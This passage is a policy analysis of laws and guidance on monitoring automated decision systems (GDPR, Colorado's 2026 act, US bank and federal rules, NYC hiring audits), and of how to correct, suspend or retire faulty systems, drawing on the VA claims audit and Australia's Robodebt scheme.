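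Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation can avoid it by having a person make the decision, as long as that person has real influence over it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when the lender that receives the score draws strongly on it. A bank employee's signature therefore does not necessarily take the score out of Article 22. The ruling also applies Article 22 to the credit score's provider, which is often the only party that can see how the score works.

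Article 22 of the GDPR provides for the review of individual cases, so a successful challenge corrects one decision but can leave the faulty scoring system unchanged. A recital calls on organisations to use sound statistical methods and minimise errors, but recitals are not binding by themselves. The rules on impact assessments come closer to requiring monitoring, because organisations must review these assessments at least when the risk of the processing changes. However, they will notice some of these changes only if they are already monitoring the system.

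Two other European laws require more repeated checks in limited areas. Medical device rules require manufacturers to monitor their products after sale, so the exemption for unchanged systems leaves a smaller gap in hospitals than in hiring. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their risks and undergo an independent audit every year. Users can also challenge an account suspension, and the platform may not decide the challenge by automated means alone. A platform that estimates users' ages should include wrong estimates among the risks it assesses, but the law does not require it to calculate a particular error rate.

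### Colorado's change of direction

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024. It would have required deployers to run a risk management programme, complete an impact assessment at least once a year, and review each system annually for discrimination. The assessment would have had to describe how the deployer measured performance and monitored the system after launch. This would have been one of the clearest requirements in America for private companies that screen tenants or job applicants to keep monitoring their systems.

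The duty never took effect. Legislators delayed the act to June 2026, and on 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. Businesses had criticised the broad risk-management obligations and the impact assessments, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many in the technology industry feared the old act would lead companies to avoid Colorado.

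The new act covers automated tools that "materially influence" a consequential decision about a consumer, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains. Suppose a landlord in Denver uses a score to choose tenants and turns a woman down. The act gives her a series of rights:

1. The landlord must disclose the use of the tool beforehand.
2. After the refusal, the landlord has 30 days to explain it.
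3. She can request the personal data that the tool used and have factual errors corrected.
4. She can ask for meaningful human review and reconsideration.

Under the last right, the landlord has to offer human review only where it is commercially reasonable, as Dupree points out in *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*. A landlord with 40 applicants will find it hard to refuse a review. An employer with 2,000 applicants for every position might argue that it cannot review them all, although people rejected in such numbers are the least likely to have had any human attention before they were rejected.

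If the tool has confused the applicant with someone who was evicted, these rights should be enough to correct the mistake. They will not help applicants discover that the tool scores people with short rental histories too harshly, because each of those people will see only a correct record and a low score. They also do nothing for someone who never received an adverse decision. Colorado has replaced a law that required deployers to look for errors with one that lets affected people report them.

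Enforcement is also limited. Only the attorney general can bring a case under the act, and Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* notes that individuals have no right to sue under it. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give a company 60 days to fix any fixable violation, unless the violation is known or repeated. This exception fairly treats deliberate violations more harshly than careless ones, but it might also make a cautious lawyer less keen on internal checks, because finding a problem removes the company's defense that it didn't know.

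But the act also voids contract clauses that would make one party pay for another party's own discriminatory use of automated decisions, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Providers and their customers can no longer pass all of this risk to each other, so each has some financial reason to check whether the scores discriminate. Holland & Knight also list accommodations for health organisations, insurers, creditors, schools and regulated medical devices, so many of the deployers whose scores have the most serious consequences face adapted rules.

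Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the attorney general must adopt rules by 1 January 2027 on what companies disclose after an adverse outcome. The act is due to start the same day, so a company that waits for the rules could have no time to change its letters. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine warned that a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the start.

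### What American bank regulators now expect

Banks have the most detailed guidance on monitoring, but it is also the least binding. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC issued joint guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. According to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), it replaced SR 11-7, the model risk guidance American banks had used since 2011, and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. The OCC issued the same text to national banks in *Model Risk Management* (2026) and rescinded its own earlier guidance.

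The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes two activities that follow the old credit-scoring practice of checking both applicants and repayments. Ongoing monitoring checks whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients, data or markets change. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what actually happened. If the results fall too far outside what the bank had decided to accept, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model.

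Several other parts of the guidance would be useful well beyond banking, and a hospital could adopt them with few changes. The guidance recommends an inventory of models and clear responsibility for each task. It describes "effective challenge" as criticism from people with the expertise to find a fault, enough independence to report it, and enough standing to get it corrected. It also advises banks to monitor models they buy, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

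Regulators will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act if its poor management of models breaks a law or amounts to an unsafe practice. The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no fixed schedule for reviewing models, whereas SR 11-7 advised banks to review each one at least once a year.

The guidance also has gaps in its scope. A footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) because they are new and changing fast. A bank should use its existing risk management to decide how to control these tools, but the guidance gives no specific advice on monitoring a language model that assesses loan applications, even though a provider can change such a model's behaviour overnight. The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no statistical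 or economic theory behind them, so a formula like DUO's would again not be covered.

The guidance mainly protects the bank. It defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and wrongly refusing a borrower loses the bank only a little business. A bank could follow the guidance carefully and still give little attention to good applicants who score below the threshold.

American credit law adds two binding duties. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, lenders must either give refused applicants the specific reasons or tell them they can ask for the reasons. Lenders may also use age as a predictive factor in a credit score only if the scoring system is statistically sound, which includes periodically revalidating it and adjusting it to maintain its predictive ability. This duty to keep testing scores has existed for decades, but it applies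 only to lenders that use age in their scores.

### Federal agencies, New York employers and British devices

In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets minimum practices for US federal agencies using "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before use, assess its impact and monitor it for declining performance and harm. They must also train its operators, provide human oversight and give affected people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to adopt these practices, and must stop using a system that does not comply unless a senior official grants a waiver.

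The OMB memorandum appears to cover the veterans' Care Assessment Needs score. If so, the Veterans Health Administration now has to do regularly what Kolla and colleagues did as research. The memorandum does not bind private companies or state agencies, such as the one that cut home care in Arkansas. A later administration can also withdraw it without a vote in Congress, as the current administration did when it replaced a 2024 memorandum.

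Under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer may use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has examined them for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each rate by the rate for the group selected most often. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates that it uses the tool. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require the auditor to test whether the tool predicts job performance.

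An employer can comply with this kind of law by publishing a ratio pooled across positions, which can hide low ratios for particular positions, as in the pymetrics data.

The evidence on enforcement is poor. Researchers from Cornell University, Data & Society and Consumer Reports checked the websites of 391 employers in early 2024 and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and an employer can decide that its tool falls outside the law because a person makes the final decision. But outsiders cannot tell these employers from those that failed to comply, which is a serious defect in a law about transparency.

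In a December 2025 report, the state comptroller's auditors examined the city's enforcement. The responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. It reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. Enforcement that relies on complaints works badly when rejected applicants do not know that a tool scored them, let alone that an audit is missing.

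Since June 2025, manufacturers of medical devices in Great Britain, including software, have had to run a planned system for monitoring their products after sale and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. The medicines regulator also offers guidance on what to look for in real-world monitoring. The legal requirements apply to the manufacturer rather than the hospital, so comparing the software's scores with patients' outcomes depends on the hospital's cooperation.

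### Are lighter rules better?

Supporters of lighter rules reasonably object to the cost. A shop with 15 employees that buys a CV-sorting tool cannot carry out an audit like Stanford's every year and would learn little from its few applicants. A fixed yearly assessment is also too infrequent for a sepsis alarm and more frequent than a practice quiz needs. But it would be better to give more of the work to providers, who can spread it over many customers, and to require deployers to send those providers the outcomes. Colorado's new act removes the yearly assessment without doing this.

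The European Union's main argument for delay was that technical standards were missing. These standards tell a provider in detail how to meet the Act's general requirements, and a provider that follows an official one is presumed to comply. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard, on quality management, had appeared by then. The European Union concluded that keeping the original date would have raised the cost of compliance without good reason.

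Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, disputes the emphasis on standards, because they are voluntary and a provider can show compliance in other ways. The law does require each member state to have authorities to enforce it, and many governments were late in setting these up. If Caroli is right, part of the delay rewarded governments for being late.

The argument from standards is also stronger for some duties than for others. A provider may reasonably want to know how accurate a CV sorter has to be before paying for a formal assessment, but a deployer needs no European standard to name the person responsible for a system, keep its scores or suspend it when it appears dangerous. Legislators could have postponed the design requirements and let these deployer duties under Article 26 start on time.

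Industry wanted more than a delay. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) asked for a "robust legacy clause", meaning strong protection for systems already on the market. Raposo (2026) makes a similar objection to the amendment in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only gain Brussels time. On her view, companies will face the same bad rules in December 2027. The Act's defenders also criticise the delay, but because people will have gone without good rules for 16 months.

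The most convincing argument for lighter rules is that they allow flexibility. No single measure suits a credit score, an essay grader and a sepsis alarm, and staff could end up filling in a compulsory template without thinking. The European Union gave flexibility as a reason for making the template voluntary. But a duty with no minimum content is hard to enforce, because an inspector cannot easily tell whether a plan was designed to suit the system or to save money.

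A law could let an organisation choose what to measure and still require it to record what it measures, how often, which result would be unacceptable, and what the last result was. A small lender could do this on one page. If the last result were missing, an inspector could tell that something was wrong without a technical standard.

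## When should a system be corrected, suspended or retired?

In April 2020 an analyst at the Veterans Benefits Administration (VBA), which pays benefits to American veterans and their families, reported a fault in software that decides claims. The software's decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence, although the law requires a summary of the evidence considered. The VBA closed the report that month without acting, because it judged that the decision and the letter together listed enough evidence. In 2025 inspectors told the VBA that none of the 160 decisions they sampled described the evidence properly.

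The analyst noticed the fault, but nobody was required to check whether the warning was correct before closing it. Monitoring achieves little unless the deployer has decided in advance how to respond to a bad result.

### From the alarm to the letter

Suppose a hospital treats about 150 sepsis cases a month, and its alarm caught 60% of them at launch. In May it catches only 66, or 44%. A response plan could work like this:

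1. **Threshold.** The hospital had decided that any month below 48% requires action. This is three standard errors below 60%, so chance alone would rarely produce such a month.
2. **Decision.** The head of the emergency department receives the figure and has one day to decide whether the alarm stays on. She writes down her reasons, even if she decides to do nothing.
3. **Diagnosis.** An analyst checks the cheapest explanations first, starting with the data. The laboratory renamed a blood test in late April, and the software now treats that test as missing.
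4. **Fallback.** Nurses screen patients by hand in the meantime, as they did before the hospital had an alarm.
5. **Correction.** The analyst links the new name to the old field. The model itself stays the same.
6. **Renewed testing.** She runs the corrected system on May's stored records. It catches the same 66 patients and 23 more, which makes 59%.
7. **Notice.** The hospital tells its nurses, the provider and the 23 patients or their families.

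The fallback may have to start before anyone has diagnosed the fault, because finding a renamed field can take an afternoon or a month. Nurses also have to keep practising the fallback while the alarm works.

*Statement 37*, part of an Australian government standard for AI, covers the early steps. Under the standard, agencies should define thresholds, severity levels, and who receives each alert. They should also have a decision matrix showing which component to update, so that staff don't retrain a model when the fault is in the data.

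### Worse than at launch, or worse than the fallback?

A hospital alarm that catches 44% of the patients it should, down from 60%, may still be worth leaving on. If nurses screening by hand would catch only 35%, switching it off would mean about 13 more missed patients a month. In that case, the hospital should keep the alarm on, add manual screening and repair the alarm quickly. By contrast, pausing a fraud score that sends inspectors to innocent people's homes costs the agency some money but spares those people a visit.

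| Decision | Reasonable when |
|---|---|
| Correct it while it runs | The faulty system still does better than the fallback |
| Suspend it | The fallback does better, or the use may be unlawful, or errors are severe and nobody knows how many there are |
| Retire it | The purpose or the chosen outcome is wrong, repairs keep failing, or nobody can maintain it |

Some reasons to retire a system never set off an alarm, so a deployer also needs fixed dates for reconsidering it. The Council on Criminal Justice's *AI User Decision Framework* (2026), written by an American think tank's task force for police, courts, prisons and community organisations, recommends a full reassessment every year for systems with substantial risk. Low-risk systems get one before the contract is renewed. Certain events should trigger a new assessment at once:

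- a major update or a significant change in what the system can do
- a new use
- signs of poor performance
- a better alternative
- a new concern about people's rights

The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix H* adds changes in the law and use on new populations as reasons to reassess a system. It assigns the reassessment to vendors, which is hard to reconcile with the framework's own advice to get independent validation and not rely on vendors' claims. Vendors could instead supply the data while an independent party does the testing.

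For systems already in use, the Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix I* (2026) suggests asking whether the agency would approve the system if it were proposed today. An agency that would generally avoid such a system should look for alternatives and plan a transition, and should not renew the contract without a review by its leaders. The agency then records whether it will continue, modify or discontinue the system, who approved this decision, and when it will next reassess the system.

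The framework sets no threshold for poor performance, so each agency has to choose its own. The Council also does not say how small agencies would find the expertise, and it offers no evidence yet that agencies following the framework catch more faults.

### Four repairs and their risks

When the data are sound and the scores are still wrong, the deployer or provider has four main options.

| Repair | Suits | New risk |
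|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold | A good ranking with too many or too few people flagged | More false alarms, or more missed cases |
| Recalibrate (adjust the predicted rates) | A risk that has risen or fallen for everyone | A correct average that hides errors in subgroups |
| Retrain (refit the model on newer records) | A changed relation between data and outcome | Learning from outcomes that the system itself altered |
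| Replace | A wrong outcome or purpose | Unfamiliar faults, and no history to compare with |

Changing the threshold is quick, but it would have been a poor fix for Pennsylvania's mortality score in 2020. Lowering it from 10% to 8% would have flagged more patients, but probably few of the seriously ill ones without blood tests, because patients without tests scored far below 10% on average.

Recalibrating a system often has the same effect as moving its decision threshold. If an analyst lowers everyone's predicted log-odds by the same amount, the ranking does not change, and yes-or-no decisions come out as if she had raised the threshold. The choice between the two matters when people use the predicted percentage itself, as a lender does when it sets interest rates.

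Applying the same adjustment to everyone can also make predictions less accurate for some groups. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for two equally large groups, and the true risks are now 10% and 20%. Recalibrating to the average raises every prediction to 15%. This makes the overall calibration ratio perfect, but the prediction becomes too high for the first group, for which it was correct before, and is still too low for the second.

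Retraining can correct each group separately, but it needs enough recent outcomes from each, and it can change the order of people as well as the level of risk. In this example, a retrained model makes fewer errors on average and harms a subgroup:

| | People | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 9,000 | 900 (10%) | 720 (8%) |
| Subgroup | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 160 (16%) |
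| Everyone | 10,000 | 1,000 (10%) | 880 (8.8%) |

A provider that tests only the average would release this update as an improvement. To catch the problem, it has to run both versions on the same people, including enough from the subgroup. If the old rate is known, checking about 220 cases from the subgroup would give an 80% chance of noticing the rise from 10% to 16%.

A system that predicts the wrong thing, as the American health score did when it predicted cost, can only be fixed by replacing it. The replacement can be modest. In that case, the researchers and the manufacturer kept the inputs and the training method and changed only the outcome the score predicted.

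### Changes approved in advance

Requiring a new application for every change gives manufacturers a reason to leave faults unfixed. The American regulator, the FDA, therefore lets makers of medical AI include a predetermined change control plan in their original application. The manufacturer can then make the approved changes without applying again, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) explains.

Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan has three parts. For a sepsis alarm, they might read as follows:

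- **The planned changes.** The manufacturer will refit the model once a year on the latest two years of records.
- **The method for developing, testing and introducing them.** It will compare the new version with the old one on 5,000 later patients, and release it only if it misses no more cases overall or in any listed age group.
- **An assessment of their impact.** Refitting may raise the number of alarms in some hospitals, so each hospital will receive its own expected figure.

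The FDA approves the method before anyone has seen the results, so the plan depends on the quality of its tests. If the second part of the plan named only average accuracy, the update in the table above would pass. A plan also covers only changes that the manufacturer foresaw, and it permits those changes but does not require anyone to make them. A hospital still has to install the new version and check its own threshold. Even so, the approach compares well with the European Union's exemption for old systems, which can give a provider a reason not to repair one.

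### 8,000 defective decisions or letters

The software that the VBA's analyst complained about handles claims from survivors of veterans whose deaths were connected to their service. It reads scanned documents, applies fixed rules and, if a claim meets them, grants a monthly payment and writes the letter without human involvement. Staff handle every claim that it cannot grant. Its output is a class ("entitled") instead of a number.

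The VA Office of Inspector General's audit, *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026), covers an estimated 8,119 grants from September 2023 to August 2024. Inspectors sampled 80 cases in which high blood pressure had contributed to the death and 80 others, checked each one against the law and the agency's manual, and weighted the results to represent all the grants.

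| Fault | Cases in the sample of 160 | Estimate for all grants |
|---|---|---|
| Decision does not describe the evidence properly | 160 | Nearly all |
| Letter omits findings in the survivor's favour | 145 | At least 7,000 |
| Wrong payment | 9 | At least 189 |

The radio station WHQR reported the results under the headline *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims* (2026). The 98% refers to the roughly 8,000 cases in which the decision or the letter was defective. In most cases the evidence supported the grant, so the figure does not mean that 98% of survivors received money they were not entitled to.

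The defects still matter because findings in a survivor's favour bind later officials unless there is a clear error. If a widow's letter omits those findings, she may have to argue the same point again.

The wrong payments are a separate and much smaller group. The inspectors estimated that they totaled at least $2.7 million, including underpayments as well as the overpayments that WHQR mentions. Their best estimate was $6.7 million, but it was based on only nine cases, so they reported a cautious lower limit. In one case, the software treated a death from pulmonary hypertension as one from ordinary hypertension, a different condition, and the family received more than $22,000.

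The VBA did review its automated decisions, but its checklist mainly covered whether the software had read the data correctly, followed its rules and been right to grant the claim. Such a review does not catch a rule that leaves evidence out of every decision. The VBA replied that its longer checklist for staff is meant to find differences between people, which software does not have. That is a fair reason not to check the same template 8,000 times, but someone still has to check once that the template follows the law.

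The VA Office of Inspector General recommended that the Veterans Benefits Administration (VBA) strengthen and monitor the automation, revise the checklist, and ask its lawyers whether it had described the automation properly to Congress. The VBA said its decisions were lawful but agreed to improve them on a new platform by the end of October 2026. In March 2025 its staff had accepted the findings about evidence, but decisions from that autumn still had similar errors. In July 2026 the inspectors closed the recommendations about the checklist and the legal review, but left open the one about strengthening and monitoring the automation.

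The manual required a long explanation in each decision, but nearly all the automated decisions lacked one. When the department learned this, it deleted the requirement instead of repairing the system. The inspectors agreed that a short explanation is often enough, but the software cannot identify the cases that need a longer one.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated debts for people who had received welfare benefits. According to an overview by the royal commission that investigated it, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the Department of Human Services took a person's yearly income from tax records. If the person did not explain a discrepancy, the department spread that income evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole year.

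Suppose a woman earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half a year, then loses her job and spends the other half on benefits, correctly declaring no income. The software spreads her yearly income of 26,000 dollars evenly across the year and counts 1,000 dollars as income for every fortnight she was on benefits. The department then demands money back, even though Australian law based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight.

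The departments received warnings before and throughout the scheme.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Government lawyers doubt that averaging is lawful | Officials leave averaging out of the proposal to cabinet |
| December 2016 to January 2017 | Many press reports of wrong debts | The department pauses the online system, then resumes |
| By 2018 | Tribunal members set aside debts based on averaging | The department corrects those cases and continues |
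| August 2018 | Outside solicitors advise in a draft that averaging is not permissible | Nobody has the draft completed or acts on it |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that averaging alone cannot prove a debt | The government stops the practice in November |

The department's own analysis in 2014 showed that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). By late January 2017, about 99,000 people had debts based on averaging.

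The 2017 pause shows why a suspension needs a condition for ending. The department worked on technical problems and on people's experience of the online system, but it kept the averaging. It restarted the system after the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that the system was consistent with the law. A better condition for restarting would have been a fresh comparison of averaged debts with hand-calculated ones.

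The department also had a fallback in the method it had used for years, in which staff examined about 20,000 files a year and asked employers for details before raising a debt. The new system sent out 20,000 notices a week. Returning to the old method would have meant giving up most of the savings the government had announced, so the fallback was available but politically very hard to use.

A response plan would not necessarily have been enough, because thresholds and named decision-makers work only if the people concerned pass on what they know. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and cleared four other people. One of the two had intentionally misled another department while officials were preparing the proposal, and the other had misled the Ombudsman.

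Several recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) make it harder for departments to leave warnings unaddressed. The commission recommended that departments finish draft legal advice within three months or record why they did not, bring important tribunal rulings to senior officials, and respond to feedback from frontline staff. It also proposed a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, and the government accepted this proposal, according to UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response*. The legal scholar Terry Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individuals better but do little about the structural causes of such harm.

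### What is owed to people already scored?

Stopping a faulty system protects people it has not yet scored, but those it has already scored still have the refusal, debt or low mark. The deployer should find them without waiting for complaints.

Suppose a lender discovers in December that its software has misread one type of income since March. It corrects the software and reruns the 6,000 applications from those months. Of the people it refused, 150 would now pass, and of the people it accepted, 90 would now fail. The lender should write to the 150, explain the error and offer a new decision. It should leave the 90 loans in place, because the error was its own and those borrowers have relied on the decision.

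This is possible only if the lender stored several things for each application:

- the inputs as they were that day, because income and addresses change
- the version of the system, including any prompt
- the threshold, the score and the final decision
- any override and the reason for it

The Council on Criminal Justice asks for decision logs and override records of this kind for systems with substantial risk. Keeping personal data for years gives thieves more time to steal it and officials more time to misuse it. It is reasonable to keep the data until the outcome is known and the time for an appeal has passed. If the provider of a language model has withdrawn the version that marked last year's essays, nobody can run it again, and the new version may be stricter. The university then needs teachers to re-mark the stored essays, starting with those just below the pass mark.

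Under Robodebt, the department made the people it accused responsible for keeping records. Its website had told them to keep payslips for six months, but it then asked about income from as long as five years earlier. The government eventually refunded 746 million dollars to about 381,000 people, close to 2,000 dollars each on average, and cancelled another 1.75 billion in debts, without making each person prove their case. A blanket remedy like this also benefits some people who did owe money, but a deployer should accept that when its own unsound method leaves it unable to tell who they are. The refunds could not make up for the distress, or for the time people had spent searching for old payslips.

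The Veterans Affairs audit made three recommendations, but none was to send survivors corrected letters. Claire Hillan Sosa, a disability lawyer, told WHQR that people whose claims were denied in a defective notice may still have an open claim. The audit covered only claims that were granted, so it does not show how many such denials exist. Hillan Sosa thought the department was unlikely to demand back money it had paid by mistake. It might try to end the payments, though, in which case survivors have a limited time to ask for a hearing.

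### Who ends a system, and what comes next?

Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, collected 61 automated public systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned. Governments banned 18 of them in advance, mostly facial recognition systems, and stopped three during development, nine after a trial and 31 after they had gone into use. Most cases had several causes.

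| Factor in the decision | Cases out of 61 |
|---|---|
| Officials' doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media coverage | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Officials' concerns about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |

Officials' doubts are the most common factor in ending systems. But of the 31 systems already in use, 17 ended after critical media coverage and 18 after a government review or legal challenge, with some overlap. Outsiders therefore often had to push before an agency gave up a system already in use. The sample probably exaggerates their role, because Redden and colleagues found cases through experts, news reports and public documents. These sources may miss cases where an agency quietly stopped using a useless score.

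An agency can decide against a system more easily if it asks for criticism early. The German state of Baden-Württemberg invited an outside review of a crime prediction system while still testing it, and the review contributed to the state's decision not to adopt the system.

After a system is retired, patients still need screening and agencies still have to choose whom to check for fraud. The Council on Criminal Justice advises agencies to record, before they adopt a system, how staff make the decision without it and how often they are wrong. Without that baseline, an agency cannot tell whether returning to human judgement is an improvement. If the agency buys a new system instead, it should run the old and new systems on the same cases for a while. The VBA is replacing one automated platform with another, and the old fault could carry over in a letter template if nobody checks the template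 against the law.

DUO switched to random selection, which is unusually easy to monitor. Every student has the same chance of being checked, so the share of checks that uncover misuse is an estimate of the rate of misuse among all students.
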